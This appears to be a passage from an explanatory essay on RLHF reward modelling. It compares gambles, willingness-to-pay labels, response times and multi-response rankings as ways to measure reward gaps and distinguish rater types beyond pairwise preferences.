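A gamble can measure a reward gap without any link. Suppose A is the worst of three responses and C the best, and a rater chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If she maximises expected reward, she is indifferent at the probability p\* where the gamble's expected reward equals r(B). For the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 3, p\* is 1/3. Setting r(A) = 0 and r(C) = 1 gives r(B) = p\*. The gamble therefore identifies the three rewards up to shift and scale, whereas ordinary choices under an unknown shared link leave a range of possible values for r(B).

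To find p\*, we can start at p = 0.5 and move up or down depending on her choice, halving the range each time. Five error-free answers would narrow the range to a width of about 0.03. If she makes errors, we can repeat the questions and look for the probability at which she chooses the gamble half the time. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee used this idea in 1951 to estimate the utility of money from bets that people accepted about half the time.

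Precise answers would still take many labels. In Wang and colleagues' example, outcome 2 was worth 0.621 on this scale under the logistic link, and the gamble was worth 0.61. If raters judged the gamble with the same logistic noise as the outcomes, they would prefer outcome 2 only 50.6 per cent of the time. It would take about 28,000 labels to put that result two standard errors from an even split.

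The half-and-half point can also mislead when a rater's attitude to risk varies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which someone chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. Because her taste for risk varies, she takes the gamble only 40 per cent of the time. Yet the gamble has a slightly higher average utility than the certain unit, because she values it far more on the occasions when she wants it.

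The assumption that people maximise an expected value may not hold. Benkert and colleagues cite response-time evidence that two well-known violations of it, the common ratio and common consequence effects, reflect real preferences instead of noise. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani add that measured risk preferences often differ between methods, and even when the same method is repeated. These findings concern money, and raters may find it even harder to judge gambles between pieces of text.

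If a rater maximises the expected square root of reward, she is indifferent at 0.58 instead of 1/3. This is the right value for B if a developer wants to respect her choices under uncertainty. But it reflects her caution as well as the strength of her preferences, so it doesn't accurately measure how much better C is than B.

If each gamble involves responses to only one prompt, the unit of reward can still differ between prompts. To put two prompts on the same scale, we could offer the rater a choice between a sure improvement on the first and a chance p of an improvement on the second. If the rater is indifferent at p = 0.02, the improvement on the second prompt is worth 50 times as much as the improvement on the first.

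### Why trade-offs between prompts need more than an order

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always choose the best available language model from labels that record only which response is better. The proof uses two models that give different answers to only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 to a question of style. The table gives example values for two possible developers.

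| | Advantage of model 1 on the medical question | Advantage of model 2 on the style question | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers prefer the same answer to each question, so they give identical labels. An algorithm given only those labels must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them no matter how many more labels of the same kind it gets.

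The theorem matters only if a developer cannot combine the better answer to each question in one model. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training involves trade-offs. When they tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, the loss rose on 27 per cent of them, although the average loss fell.

The proof also assumes error-free labels. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, a gap of 10 would give a choice probability of 0.99995 and a gap of 1 would give 0.73, so repeated labels would distinguish the two developers. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would almost always reject both dangerous medical advice and an obvious spelling error. The stakes can therefore differ greatly even when choice probabilities are similar. This objection is to the shared link and goes beyond what their theorem proves.

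### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If w is the stated amount, the reward model minimises the average of

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

If utility is linear in money, each stated amount measures a reward gap in monetary units that are the same for every prompt. Fitting rewards to these amounts by least squares estimates their mean, so errors that average to zero cancel. Averaging the amounts over raters gives the raters' average reward gap in money, which anonymous choices cannot identify.

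Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, who gave more than 25,000 such judgements on pairs from two existing datasets. Each training pair went to one person. Stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than giving an ordinary label. The payments were hypothetical, but the researchers cite evidence that real ones are usually not very different. For some labels, people measured improvements against a reference improvement instead of in money.

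The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in judging one pair. It does not restrict how reward gaps vary across thousands of different pairs. Whitfill and Slocum take the distribution of stated amounts as evidence against the model because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve, but this comparison does not test the model.

Their most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90 per cent of the time, and direct preference optimisation did so 83 per cent of the time. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent respectively. This supports the claim that stated amounts help with trade-offs, but the researchers expanded this design after promising pilot results,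 which may have inflated the difference.

They also trained a chatbot on the full dataset.

| Measure | Direct preference optimisation | Training on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

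The method did better on pairs with high stated amounts and worse on style, as its aim would suggest. Weighting by stated amount favours a method trained on those amounts, so the benchmark provides more independent evidence, though both win rates are low.

The main objection is that money is worth different amounts to different people. One rater might pay $10 to correct a factual error, and another with less money might pay $1, even if both care equally. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for wealth, but if the second rater offers less because she cares less, it gives her preferences too much weight. Whether she cares less or has less money cannot be determined from her stated amounts. Whitfill and Slocum treat the goal as satisfying the developer's preferences. In theory, this avoids having to combine different people's values, but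 the amounts still come from several people.

Before training, Whitfill and Slocum also remove the original scale of the stated amounts by rescaling them to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry rewards, so that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect. The relative sizes of the gaps come from the raters, but how far the policy moves still depends on the Bradley–Terry scale.

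### Rankings that distinguish types of rater

Rankings of three or more responses can show which preferences occur together in the same person. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with the result that pairwise labels cannot identify hidden types of rater. According to the survey, identifying these types requires rankings of at least three responses.

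A small example shows why. In each population below, half the raters have one ranking and half have the other, and nobody makes errors.

| Population | Half the raters | The other half | Every pairwise probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0.5 |
| Second | B, A, C | C, A, B | 0.5 |

Anonymous pairwise labels split evenly for every pair in both populations. Full rankings distinguish them, because everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there. Several labels from each rater would also distinguish the populations if we knew who gave each label. In the first population, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, and in the second, nobody does.

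Rankings of three responses are necessary but may not be enough. Three responses have six possible rankings, whose probabilities add up to one, so the data provide five independent numbers. Suppose each type of rater ranks responses by the formula that ResponseRank uses for comparisons, with its own rewards. Two types then have five unknowns, namely two reward gaps for each type and the share of raters in the first type. Three types have eight unknowns, too many for rankings of three responses to determine.

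Rankings, like pairwise choices, provide no common unit for averaging rewards across people, even if we can identify the types.

### Comparing costs and assumptions

| Extra data | Cost | What it can identify | Main new assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Cheap to record, but requires repeated choices | The better response, or the ordering of gaps if the noise is symmetric | Speed depends on the perceived gap in the same way for both responses, and for all pairs when ordering gaps |
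| Relative strength signals | Little, if the signal already exists | The ordering of gaps | The signal rises with the gap within each group |
| Gambles | Several questions for each response | Rewards up to shift and scale | Raters maximise expected reward |
| Willingness to pay | About 6 to 10 per cent more time per label | Every reward gap, in money | Utility is linear in money, and raters' amounts are comparable |
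| Rankings of three or more | More responses to read for each task | Types of rater, in some cases | A limited number of types, each with a known kind of noise |

Willingness to pay provides the most information for a small increase in labelling time, but it requires the strongest assumptions about how people value money. Relative strength signals require much weaker assumptions, and the ordering of gaps they provide may be enough for training with a fixed divergence budget. Developers can record response times automatically, but the failure of response times on MultiPref suggests they should be tested on a simple labelling task before anyone relies on them.

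Developers could also ask the same rater both what she would pay for a better response and which gambles between responses she would accept. If she would pay $1 to replace A with B and $3 to replace A with C, she should be indifferent between B and a gamble with a one-third chance of C and otherwise A. If she is indifferent only when the chance of C is 0.58, she may be cautious about risk, or $3 may not be worth three times as much to her as $1. Repeating the gamble with sums of money instead of responses would help show which.
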